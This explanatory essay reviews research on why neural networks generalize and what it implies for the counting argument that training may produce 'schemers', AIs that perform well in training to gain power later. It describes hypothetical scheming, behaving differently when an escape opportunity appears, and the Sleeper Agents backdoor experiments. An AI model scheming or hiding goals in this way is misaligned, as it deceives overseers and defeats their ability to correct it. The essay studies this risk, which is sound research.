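# What evidence on neural network generalization shows about the counting argument for scheming

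## The counting argument and the puzzle of why neural networks generalize

The counting argument in AI safety gives a reason to expect that training may produce a schemer, an AI that performs well in training as a way to gain power later. Its premise is that many different goals would lead an AI to do this, while only a few would lead it to perform well for other reasons. A training process that picks among well-performing AIs therefore seems likely to pick a schemer. The argument depends on whether such counts predict what training produces, which is a question about neural networks in general. Machine learning researchers have studied a version of it since the 2010s, in trying to explain why networks generalize.

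A neural network is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Parameter space is the set of all their possible settings. Each setting determines a function from inputs to outputs, such as which label the network gives each image, and many settings can give the same function. Training usually starts with random parameters and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The network's error on those examples is its training error, and its error on new examples from the same source is its test error. A network generalizes when its test error is about as low as its training error. It interpolates when it fits every training example exactly. Many functions can interpolate the same data but disagree on other inputs, and inductive bias is whatever makes training favour some of them over others.

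### Schemers and the two counting arguments

Later critics attacked the version of the argument in *Scheming AIs*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023). It starts from "training gamers", models that understand how their training works and aim at reward on the training episode, roughly the period over which training pushes a model to do well. A schemer is a training gamer that aims at reward to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs, in pursuit of goals that extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith put the probability of getting a schemer at about 25% if the standard training methods of the time were used to train a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

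Other kinds of model would also earn high reward. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during the episode. A "training saint" wants exactly that. Another model might want something that nearly always comes along with gold coins, and a third might want the reward itself. From here the strict counting argument goes as follows:

1. Each kind of non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
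2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode, provided that performing well in training is a good way to gain power for it.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers get high reward.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect SGD to select a schemer.

The counting argument is about the models that remain after training has weeded out everything that performs badly. Carlsmith hesitates at the fourth step because it treats SGD as if it drew at random from these individual models. He compares this to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob likes Mexican food better, the ratio is a poor guide. He also considers a made-up ratio of 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals to each non-schemer goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps' worth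 of selection cancels that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps.

Carlsmith therefore puts more weight on what he calls the hazy counting argument. The argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some strong further story about why training won't select one. The number of possible schemers is used here only to show that scheming is a serious candidate, unlike, for example, gaming training to win pay rises for the lab's staff. Carlsmith calls this argument "unprincipled and informal", and adds that "count" is a loose word for a measure, since the space of possible goals looks infinite. The question is then what measure SGD puts on the solutions open to it.

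### Random labels

Classical learning theory addressed a related question, namely when to trust a model that fits its training data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the reasoning. The capacity of a class of functions is, roughly, how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is low relative to the amount of data, then with high probability training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once, so it does not matter which one the algorithm returns. If the class can fit anything, that guarantee is gone. Losing the guarantee does not mean that the model will generalize poorly, but statisticians concluded that it would. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook as saying that "a model with zero training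 error is overfit to the training data", meaning that it has fit the accidents of its sample along with the pattern. On this view, a network with more parameters than examples was likely to generalize poorly.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing every label in CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one. A small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 parameters, fitted the random labels perfectly, but its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set and scored 85.75% on the test set. Neither run used weight decay or data augmentation, two standard safeguards against overfitting, and adding both raised test accuracy with the true labels only to 89.05%.

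A small class of functions could not have fitted random labels, so this result rules out the explanation that SGD can in practice reach only a small, well-behaved part of what the network could express. Architecture also made a large difference to test accuracy. A plain network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million parameters fitted the true labels perfectly but got only 52.39% on the test images. Across these experiments, networks that fitted their training images perfectly had test accuracies of 86%, 52% and 10%.

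Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can assign any labels to *n* inputs of *d* numbers each. For the 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of CIFAR10, cropped as in their experiments, this requires about 122,000 parameters. Some setting of those parameters therefore labels every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. There are far more wrong ways than right ways to label the test images, and critics of the counting argument later used this fact to parody the argument.

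### Double descent

In linear models, we can work out which solution SGD reaches. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results. When there are more features than training examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Zhang and colleagues worked out which one SGD reaches if the weights start at zero. Each update adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so the weights are always a linear combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits all the labels, and it is the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

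Belkin and colleagues used this minimum-norm rule to trace test error as a model grows past the interpolation threshold, the size at which it can only just fit the training data. Their simplest model passes each image through *N* fixed random features and trains only the weights on top. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, test error first fell and then rose as *N* increased, as textbooks describe. It peaked at *N* = 10,000, where there were as many features as examples and the model had "no predictive ability". As *N* grew further, test error fell below its lowest value before the peak, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. This pattern of a fall, a rise and a second fall is called double descent. A two-layer network that they trained with SGD on 4,000 digits produced a similar curve, with its threshold near 40,000 parameters (4,000 examples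 times ten classes), or about 50 hidden units.

Their explanation is that at the threshold only one exact fit is available, and its curve has to bend sharply to pass through every point. Past the threshold there are many exact fits, some of them much smoother, and the minimum-norm rule finds a smooth one. They fitted ten points on a line with 40 random features and then with 4,000. The norm, suitably scaled, dropped from about 695 to about 159, and the curve became visibly smoother. This is awkward for arguments that count solutions, because adding features added exact fits of every quality, and the prediction still got better.

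Later work has qualified the evidence from double descent. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a critique by Curth and others, who argue that measuring capacity properly restores the traditional U-shaped curve for several of the non-neural methods; the critique does not cover deep learning. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show double descent, perhaps because of common practices such as stopping training early. Belkin and colleagues had calculated that interpolating ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters, more than many image networks of the time had. The double descent curve is good evidence about how selection among exact fits can work, but weaker evidence about how large models in ordinary use behave.

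### Benign overfitting

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) explains how a model fitted by the minimum-norm rule can match wrong labels exactly and still predict well. In the paper's setting, each label is a linear function of the input plus random noise, and the model fits the noise too. Suppose the inputs vary a lot along a few directions and very slightly along a great many others. The slight variations together form a pattern that is different for each training example. The model can then fit the noise in an example's label with small weights, spread over thousands of the weak directions, that match that example's pattern. A new input has a different pattern, so those weights hardly affect its prediction.

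The exact condition concerns the covariance of the inputs. Write λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … for the variances along its principal directions. Leave out the first *k* directions, and let *S*ₖ be the sum of the variances that remain and *Q*ₖ the sum of their squares. The theorem uses two "effective ranks" of this tail:

$$r_k=\frac{S_k}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{S_k^2}{Q_k}.$$

Both measure how many directions the tail really has; if it consists of *p* equal variances, both equal *p*. Let *k*\* be the smallest *k* for which *r*ₖ is at least *bn*, where *n* is the number of examples and *b* a constant. When *k*\* is small relative to *n*, fitting the noise adds to the expected error an amount proportional, within constant factors, to

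$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

with σ² the variance of the noise. Bartlett and colleagues call a covariance benign if both fractions shrink to zero as data accumulate, and *r*₀/*n* does too, which keeps the true signal from getting lost.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1, and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. Then *r*₀/*n* is 0.02, and the other two fractions are 0.01 each for any *b* up to 100, so overfitting does little harm. With only 1,000 weak directions, no *k* meets the requirement, and the damage stays at a fixed fraction of the noise regardless of the rest of the setup.

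So the effect needs both the right data and surplus parameters, and the theorem does not apply to deep networks. Bartlett and colleagues say its assumptions fail even for extremely wide networks, which behave almost linearly, and leave the extension as an open problem. The choice of norm also matters. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that under other minimum-norm rules, such as minimizing the sum of absolute weights, the result can be very different for Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

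### Counting solutions and selecting among them

In the linear examples, infinitely many solutions fit the training data exactly, whether prediction succeeds or fails. Success depends on which solution the selection rule picks and how well that rule suits the data. This weakens the fourth step of the strict argument, which infers "probably a schemer" from "more schemers" without considering the selection rule. But it isn't evidence against scheming itself, because these results don't show whether a rule that suits handwritten digits favours or disfavours schemers. The hazy argument is weakened less, since it starts from ignorance about which models SGD favours. Changing its conclusion would require evidence about whether training favours or disfavours schemers.

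Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the point about selection a general form. He reproduces benign overfitting with a 150th-order polynomial, using a penalty that grows with the order of each term, and argues that older theory covers such cases once one stops measuring the size of the function class. One bound he uses holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every hypothesis *h* in a countable set:

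$$E(h)\le E_{\text{train}}(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(\delta\,P(h)\right)}{2n}}.$$

Here *E* is the true error, *E*<sub>train</sub> the training error, Δ the range of the error measure, *n* the number of examples, and *P*(*h*) the weight one assigns to hypothesis *h* before seeing the data. The bound does not depend on the number of hypotheses. With 50,000 examples, a hypothesis with weight 2<sup>−1000</sup> that makes no training errors has a true error rate of at most about 8.4%, at 99% confidence, no matter how many worse hypotheses fit the training data equally well.

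Wilson describes the recipe as a flexible class of functions plus a soft preference for simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this appeal to simplicity is not justified. Classical theorems tie generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of functions. The simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it, and bounds like the one above are tight only if the functions that fit the data carry high weight, which is an assumption about the world. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found a small example of this problem. When they preprocessed the MNIST digits with a wavelet transform, the norm of the minimum-norm solution rose from about 220 to 390, while test error halved. Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection seems right, and it matters for scheming because learning that SGD favours "simple" functions settles little unless we also know which measure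 of simplicity is meant and whether a schemer scores well on it.

These results also don't show where the bias in real networks comes from. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two possible explanations. One is that SGD itself favors functions that generalize. The other is that the architecture gives such functions most of the parameter space that fits the data, so almost any search would find them. The second idea led to measurements of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to compute functions of low complexity.

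### Average error and rare inputs

All of this concerns average error on inputs like those in training. A model that fails only on inputs with a total probability of one in a million has an error rate of at most one in a million, and a test set of 10,000 examples will probably contain none of those inputs. This limitation is central to the question of scheming, because a schemer does well in training and on tests of its motives. It would behave differently when it saw a real opportunity to gain power, and the tests may not have included one.

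Even a classifier with no goals can do very well on ordinary test inputs and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, consider data that fall into clusters, each with a single true label, where a small share of the training labels are wrong. They prove that with enough data, any classifier that fits every training label is open to attack across all the clusters, because nearly every input lies close to a mislabelled training point. If there are 100 equally common clusters and 1% of labels are wrong, about 76,000 examples are enough to make this 95% certain under their formula. The classifier can still be right everywhere except at the mislabelled points themselves, so its ordinary test error can be essentially zero.

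Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove something similar about the minimum-norm solution that Bartlett and colleagues studied. Unless the noise is very small, the model's average excess error goes to zero as data accumulate, while its error under small adversarial changes to the input grows without limit. The small weights that fit the noise are harmless for a typical input, but together they have a large norm, and an adversary can exploit all of them at once. The problem disappears when the labels have no noise.

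In practice, though, cleaning the labels is not enough. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR10, and found that ordinary training favours simple decision boundaries, which can be less robust than complicated ones. If so, a bias that improves average performance can also make a classifier less robust. But *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) reports that naturally occurring label errors do less damage than uniformly random ones. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that linear classifiers trained on adversarial examples can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible error, both on ordinary inputs and under moderate attack.

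## 2018 to 2021: measuring how much parameter space each function occupies

If the architecture gives most of the parameter space that fits the data to functions that generalize, it should be possible to measure this. Researchers at the University of Oxford began trying in 2018. They studied the parameter-function map, the rule that takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network then computes. If the parameters are random, the map produces a probability for each function:

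$$P(f)=\int \mathbf{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta)=f]\;P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Here θ is a parameter setting, 𝓜(θ) is the function it gives, *P*<sub>par</sub> is the distribution of the random parameters, and the indicator **1** equals 1 when the setting gives *f* and 0 otherwise. *P*(*f*) is therefore the share of parameter space, weighted by *P*<sub>par</sub>, that gives *f*. This share is the function's volume. The distribution *P* is the prior over functions, because it describes the network before training.

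### A network with 27 settings

A very small network might take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and have two weights and an offset. It outputs 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero and 0 otherwise. If each of the three parameters can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings, which give 13 different functions. Twelve settings output 0 on every input, four output 1 on every input, and the other 11 each give a different function. A random setting therefore gives the always-0 function 44% of the time, although it is only one of the 13 functions.

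Suppose the training data give the inputs (0,0) and (0,1) the label 0. Fifteen settings fit, and together they cover all four ways of labelling the other two inputs. Counting functions would give each of the four a 25% chance, while counting settings gives the always-0 function 12 chances in 15, or 80%, and each of the others about 7%. This bias helps if the true rule is "always 0", but if the true rule is AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, a random fitting setting is right only about 7% of the time.

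### Simple functions take up more space

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did the same kind of count by sampling in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The units were ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Seven binary inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible functions, almost all of which the network can express. The researchers drew up to 10<sup>10</sup> random parameter settings and counted how often each function came up.

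Some functions appeared many times in the sample, which would almost certainly contain no repeats if every function had the same volume. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the function at rank *r* was close to 1/(128 ln 2 · *r*), a curve with no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. If the curve holds for all 2<sup>128</sup> functions, *P*(*f*) varies over about 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10<sup>10</sup> can show only about ten of those directly, so most of that range is extrapolation.

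To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, its outputs on all the inputs in numerical order. The Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm reads such a string and builds a dictionary of the segments it needs to reproduce it, and repetitive strings need few segments. The complexity score is the number of dictionary entries, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times log₂ 128 = 7. Constant strings get a score of 7. All the high-probability functions had low scores, in line with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

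$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}.$$

*K̃*(*f*) is the complexity score, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network but not on *f*. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability the bound allows. The idea behind the bound is that anyone who knows the architecture can work out which functions are likely and give them short codes. A function with probability 2<sup>−20</sup> gets a code of about 20 bits, so a likely function always has a short description.

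The bound is only an upper limit and also holds for a network that gives every function the same volume, so it cannot prove that networks are biased. The evidence for that comes from the sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues also checked whether "simple" here just means lopsided, since strings made up almost entirely of 0s compress well. They trained a slightly smaller network on target functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and its errors still increased with the targets' Lempel-Ziv complexity. On random targets, the original network did no better than guessing.

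Their argument also suggests that once a network can express every function, adding parameters should hardly change *P*(*f*). That would help explain why very large networks don't necessarily overfit.

The prior can also supply the weights that a bound like Wilson's needs. Let *P*(*S*) be the total volume of all the functions that fit a training set *S* of *m* examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, a function drawn from these in proportion to volume has an expected error ε that satisfies

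$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

Valle Pérez and colleagues tried this with a convolutional network and 10,000 training images, merging the ten classes into two. On MNIST the real error was 2.3% and the bound was 13.4%. On CIFAR10 they were 32.0% and 48.5%. These bounds are loose, but both are below the 50% error of guessing, and they rose with the real error as the researchers randomized more labels.

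This explains the performance of trained networks only if SGD also picks functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested that on the small Boolean network, with 118 of the 128 inputs as training data. They had to use two variants of SGD because the plain version did not reach zero training error. Their results matched random sampling closely when they assumed widely spread random weights, and considerably less well with a narrower spread. They called the result promising and said the question needed much more work.

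### Comparing SGD with random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, ran this comparison on standard datasets. They defined two probabilities. The first is the chance of getting *f* by drawing parameters at random and keeping only draws that fit the training set:

$$P_B(f|S)=\begin{cases}P(f)/P(S) & \text{if } f \text{ fits } S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

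The 80% in the small example above is a probability of this kind. The second, *P*<sub>SGD</sub>(*f*|*S*), is the chance of reaching *f* by training from random initial parameters and stopping after the first pass through the data that ends with zero training error.

SGD moves downhill from where it starts, so the share of starting points that lead to a function could be very different from the function's volume. Mingard and colleagues argue informally that the two should match anyway, because if volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the functions with the largest volumes will usually also be the ones reached from the most starting points.

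Estimating *P*<sub>SGD</sub> was simple but took a lot of computation. For each experiment, the researchers trained between ten thousand and a million networks and counted how often each function appeared. They could not estimate *P*<sub>B</sub> this way, because networks with randomly drawn parameters would almost never fit 10,000 images. They replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. An infinitely wide network with random parameters is exactly such a process, and its architecture determines the covariances. This let them use matrix algebra to condition on the training labels and then sample predictions for new images.

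The main experiment used the numbers −1 and 1 as the two labels and took the sign of each sampled prediction as its label. Using numeric labels meant conditioning on outputs near −1 or 1, which is stricter than requiring the correct sign. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, required a further approximation that made the estimates less accurate.

The main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to all 100 test images. That leaves 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, functions that fit the training data. More than half of them make between 47 and 53 mistakes on the test images, and only about 10<sup>−23</sup> percent make three or fewer. A method that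 chose among them uniformly at random would mislabel about half of the test images.

Average test error was 1.88% across a million SGD runs and 1.61% across a million samples from the Gaussian process. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which held 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. For these functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average probability of a function that fits the data is about 10<sup>−30</sup>.

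This is strong evidence that a preference for functions that generalize was already present before training, at least in this network. But the 913 matches are not independent pieces of evidence. Mingard and colleagues also found that some test images were much harder than others, and that mistakes on different images were nearly independent. Multiplying 100 separate probabilities, one for each image, therefore predicts a function's probability fairly well. Much of the agreement arises because the same images are hard under both methods.

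They found similar agreement with other variants of SGD, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with a recurrent network that classified film reviews. It was much weaker when they randomized 20% of the training labels in the MNIST task:

| MNIST experiment | SGD error | Sampling error | Shared functions' part of SGD's probability | Shared functions' part of the sampler's probability |
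|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 100 test images | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| 20% of labels randomized, 50 test images | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

With noisy labels, training still found nearly all the functions that sampling favoured, but three quarters of the time it reached other functions, and its error was more than twice as high. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the weaker bias in *P*<sub>B</sub> when labels are noisy, which leaves differences in volume too small to outweigh the other influences on training. If they are right, volume is a good guide to what training finds only when a few functions have far more of it than the rest.

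### What the comparison leaves out

The tasks all had two classes, and the networks were wide enough for the Gaussian process to approximate them reasonably well. Pakman and colleagues object that an infinite-width approximation does not directly apply to finite, practical networks, and later tests that avoided the approximation gave conflicting results. Mingard and colleagues also found a reason for caution when they tried the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent with tiny steps in an infinitely wide network. It missed functions that held about a third of SGD's probability on MNIST, and they had no firm explanation.

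Training also has its own effects. With Adam, a common variant of SGD, and cross-entropy loss, the average error on the MNIST task was 1.13% when each update used 32 examples and 2.67% when it used 512. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order. They are small compared with a range of 30 orders of magnitude, but the larger batches more than doubled the number of mistakes.

The comparison also covers only functions that appear in a sample. Mingard and colleagues calculated *P*<sub>B</sub> for functions with many errors and found that it fell roughly exponentially as errors increased. They could not measure *P*<sub>SGD</sub> for those functions, because a million training runs never produced them. They only conjecture that SGD's probabilities fall in the same way.

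For the question of scheming, the biggest limitation is that the method defines a function as a set of labels on 50 or 100 test inputs. Two networks that agree on those inputs count as the same function, even if they behave very differently on others. A schemer and an honest model that passed all the same tests would count as one function, so the method could not compare their volumes. Larger test sets quickly become impractical because doubling the size roughly squares the number of samples needed.

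### Where the bias comes from

Mingard and colleagues cite an exact result from their earlier work that helps explain how the bias arises. In a single-layer network like the small example, but with no offset and many inputs, random weights make every possible number of 1s among the outputs equally likely. Far fewer functions output almost all 0s than output an even mix of 0s and 1s, so each of the lopsided functions gets a much larger share of the probability. The earlier work also proves that this bias becomes stronger as layers are added to infinitely wide ReLU networks.

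Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked at which components of a network are responsible. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of two-dimensional inputs and measured how quickly the output varied across the grid. A function that varies slowly has mostly low frequencies. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions, regardless of depth or the size of the weights. Because the networks were untrained, this result is distinct from the better-known spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies first during training.

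With other activation functions, such as tanh or sine, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, also raised complexity. Layer normalization and residual connections, both standard in modern language models, lowered it or kept it stable. Width made no difference, which fits the suggestion that extra parameters hardly change *P*(*f*).

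Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward any frequency. Gradient descent could train it, but the trained network did not generalize, so gradient descent alone evidently did not supply the missing bias.

A bias towards simple functions can also be a disadvantage. In one experiment, the networks had to learn a modular arithmetic function, whose output changes rapidly as the inputs change. ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples, while some networks biased towards more complex functions succeeded. In another experiment, each image showed a digit next to a coloured band, and both predicted the label during training. Networks with the strongest simplicity bias relied on the colour, while those with an intermediate bias were best at learning the digit, which was the intended task. A simplicity bias therefore favours any simple rule that fits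 the training data, including rules the designers did not intend.

### When the bias is too weak

The total volume of a class of functions is the number of functions in it times their average volume. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) applies this to classes of equal complexity. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2<sup>*K*</sup>. If each of them has a volume proportional to 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If volume falls only as 2<sup>−α*K*</sup>, with α below 1, complex functions have more total volume because there are so many more of them. With α at 0.8, a class of functions that are 100 bits more complex has about a million times as much total volume.

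To test whether this matters for generalization, Mingard and colleagues varied the bias by changing σ<sub>w</sub>, the standard deviation of the random initial weights, in ten-layer tanh networks on the same seven-input Boolean problem. Large values make these networks chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. At σ<sub>w</sub> = 1, random networks were about equally likely to compute functions at any level of complexity. At σ<sub>w</sub> = 8, each of the simplest functions still had about 10<sup>25</sup> times the volume of an average function, but random networks mostly computed complex functions because there are so many of them.

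They then trained both networks to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs. On simple targets, the chaotic network did much worse on the other 64, so training had not made up for the weaker bias. On very complex targets, both did badly. This is better evidence than the earlier correlations because the researchers changed the bias and saw generalization change with it. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its prior probability by the chance that its best functions would fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexities that training produced.

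In this experiment, each simple function had an advantage of 10<sup>25</sup> over each complex one, but the complex functions were so numerous that they still took up more parameter space in total. The number of functions can therefore matter a great deal. In the network with the stronger bias, however, simple functions kept a substantial share of the space despite being vastly outnumbered. Working out whether schemers have more of the prior than other models would require both their number and their typical volume, and none of these experiments measured either.

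Larger initial weights and more layers also made tanh networks generalize worse on MNIST and CIFAR10 images. Those networks were too big for the full calculation, so their link to the prior is inferred from the similarity to the Boolean case.

The evidence on language models is thinner. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, random weights and had it generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were simpler than random ones, and changing the activation function affected them much as it did in the small networks. But in their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases the optimizer adds during training to the untrained network's simplicity bias.

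## The dispute since 2022 over what generalization shows about schemers

People who expect scheming and people who doubt it have both cited the research on generalization. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) used it in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, to argue that training will produce schemers by default. ("Deceptive alignment" is his term for roughly what Carlsmith calls scheming.) He starts from the fact that a schemer and an honest model behave the same way in training, so inductive bias has to determine which one training produces. He compares this to a network that learns to tell blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. The network could use colour or shape, and in practice it uses colour.

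### Simplicity as a reason to expect scheming

Hubinger argued that scheming is likely whether or not the order in which a network picks up its abilities during training matters. The counting argument applies when the order matters little and similar training runs end at much the same solution. He leaned slightly towards thinking that the order matters little, partly because Mingard and colleagues had found that SGD and random sampling tend to reach the same functions on small tasks with clean labels.

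To count the possibilities, Hubinger imagines God looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. Blaise Pascal, who stands for the schemer, follows it only to stay out of hell and may otherwise want anything. Hubinger says there is essentially one possible Christ, several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals.

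A more concrete version of the argument divides a model into a world model, a procedure for finding good actions, and an objective. Hubinger assumes that every high-scoring model needs about the same world model and search procedure, so only the objectives differ in complexity. An honest model's objective has to match what training rewards, so it may need a long description. A schemer can have the simplest long-term goal available, because it can use its world model to work out what training rewards.

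Schemers also have to do extra reasoning, so a bias towards fast computation would make training less likely to produce them. Hubinger expects such a bias to help little, citing double descent. Among translation models of different sizes, the smallest that could fit the training data had the worst test error. He infers that favouring fast computation makes models generalize badly. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the models differed in width, and widening a network does not give it more consecutive steps in which to reason.

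### How much simplicity could be worth

In the *Simplicity arguments* section of his 2023 report, Carlsmith asks whether SGD selects for simplicity at all. He distinguishes two measures of simplicity, the length of a program that would reproduce the network's algorithm and the number of parameters the network uses for it. He also warns that using "simple" to mean merely "probable" would make the argument circular. The reason he finds most convincing for thinking SGD selects for simplicity is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other uses.

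Carlsmith also cites Mingard's evidence that random networks favour simple functions. He had not looked into it deeply, but he found the sampling experiments more substantial than the theoretical bound.

Even if SGD favours simplicity, he doubts that schemers gain much from it. They may need additional parameters for reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect. They also have to understand the training goal just as well as an honest model does, so the honest model needs extra parameters only to point its motivation at that goal. If a model has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, an efficient pointer to a typical one takes at most about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

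That is a negligible share of capacity, but it could still matter. If each extra bit halved a model's probability, a 50-bit advantage would multiply the odds by 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. Hubinger's argument depends on something like this relationship between simplicity and probability, though Carlsmith does not assume it. Nobody has measured the relationship for goals.

Carlsmith also points out that if simplicity bias were very strong and "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training on gold coins should produce a model with that goal. He is sceptical of this prediction. One could say instead that goals related to training are simpler for the model to adopt, but this would also favor the goals of honest models.

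### The parody about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, used the same research against the counting argument. They kept the form of Carlsmith's strict argument but replaced schemers with networks that overfit. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalize, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. By this argument, more networks overfit than generalize, so we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

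Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. They count 10,000 possible values for each number, which makes 100 million problems, and there are 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 training problems right is therefore

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}\approx 2.75\times10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

Belrose and Pope's software could not compute the share of these functions that get more than half of the other problems right. A rough calculation with logarithms puts it at one in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup>. If SGD chose uniformly among these functions, generalization would be impossible in practice, but the network did generalize.

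They also rule out the explanation that networks cannot represent the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues had deliberately trained networks that got nearly every training example right but scored no better than chance on new ones. These networks were also close in parameter space to the ones that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides the outcomes. It gives roughly the right probabilities for the faces of a die, but the wrong ones for the die's three-dimensional orientations, since a die almost never comes to rest on a corner.

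The parody works against the strict argument because it shows that even an astronomically large majority of functions can be no guide to what SGD finds. Belrose and Pope say that the same objection defeats the hazy argument, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. In a later exchange, Belrose defended the title's "no evidence" as a fair description of a negligible amount of evidence. But the failure of an argument for scheming isn't enough to justify a probability of 0.1%, which also requires reasons to think that training disfavours schemers.

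### Do known biases disfavour schemers?

Belrose and Pope offer two such reasons. One is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. The other is that networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when subtle cues suggest that it could escape.

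The measurements behind the low-frequency claim do not establish this. Teney and colleagues varied the inputs of small random networks, while a schemer would respond to what its input implies about its situation. An honest model's output must also change sharply at times, since adding "not" to an instruction can reverse the correct response. The essay does not address whether scheming requires more of these sharp changes than honest competence does, which is the comparison that matters.

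In the discussion below the essay, Hubinger cited his team's *Sleeper Agents* experiments as evidence against its argument. The team had trained language models to misbehave under certain conditions. Later safety training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that training a behaviour directly provides little evidence about deception that a model might develop in pursuit of its own goals. His objection limits what the experiments show about the origin of scheming, but they still make it hard to argue that a bias towards smooth functions prevents large models from switching to different behaviour under certain conditions.

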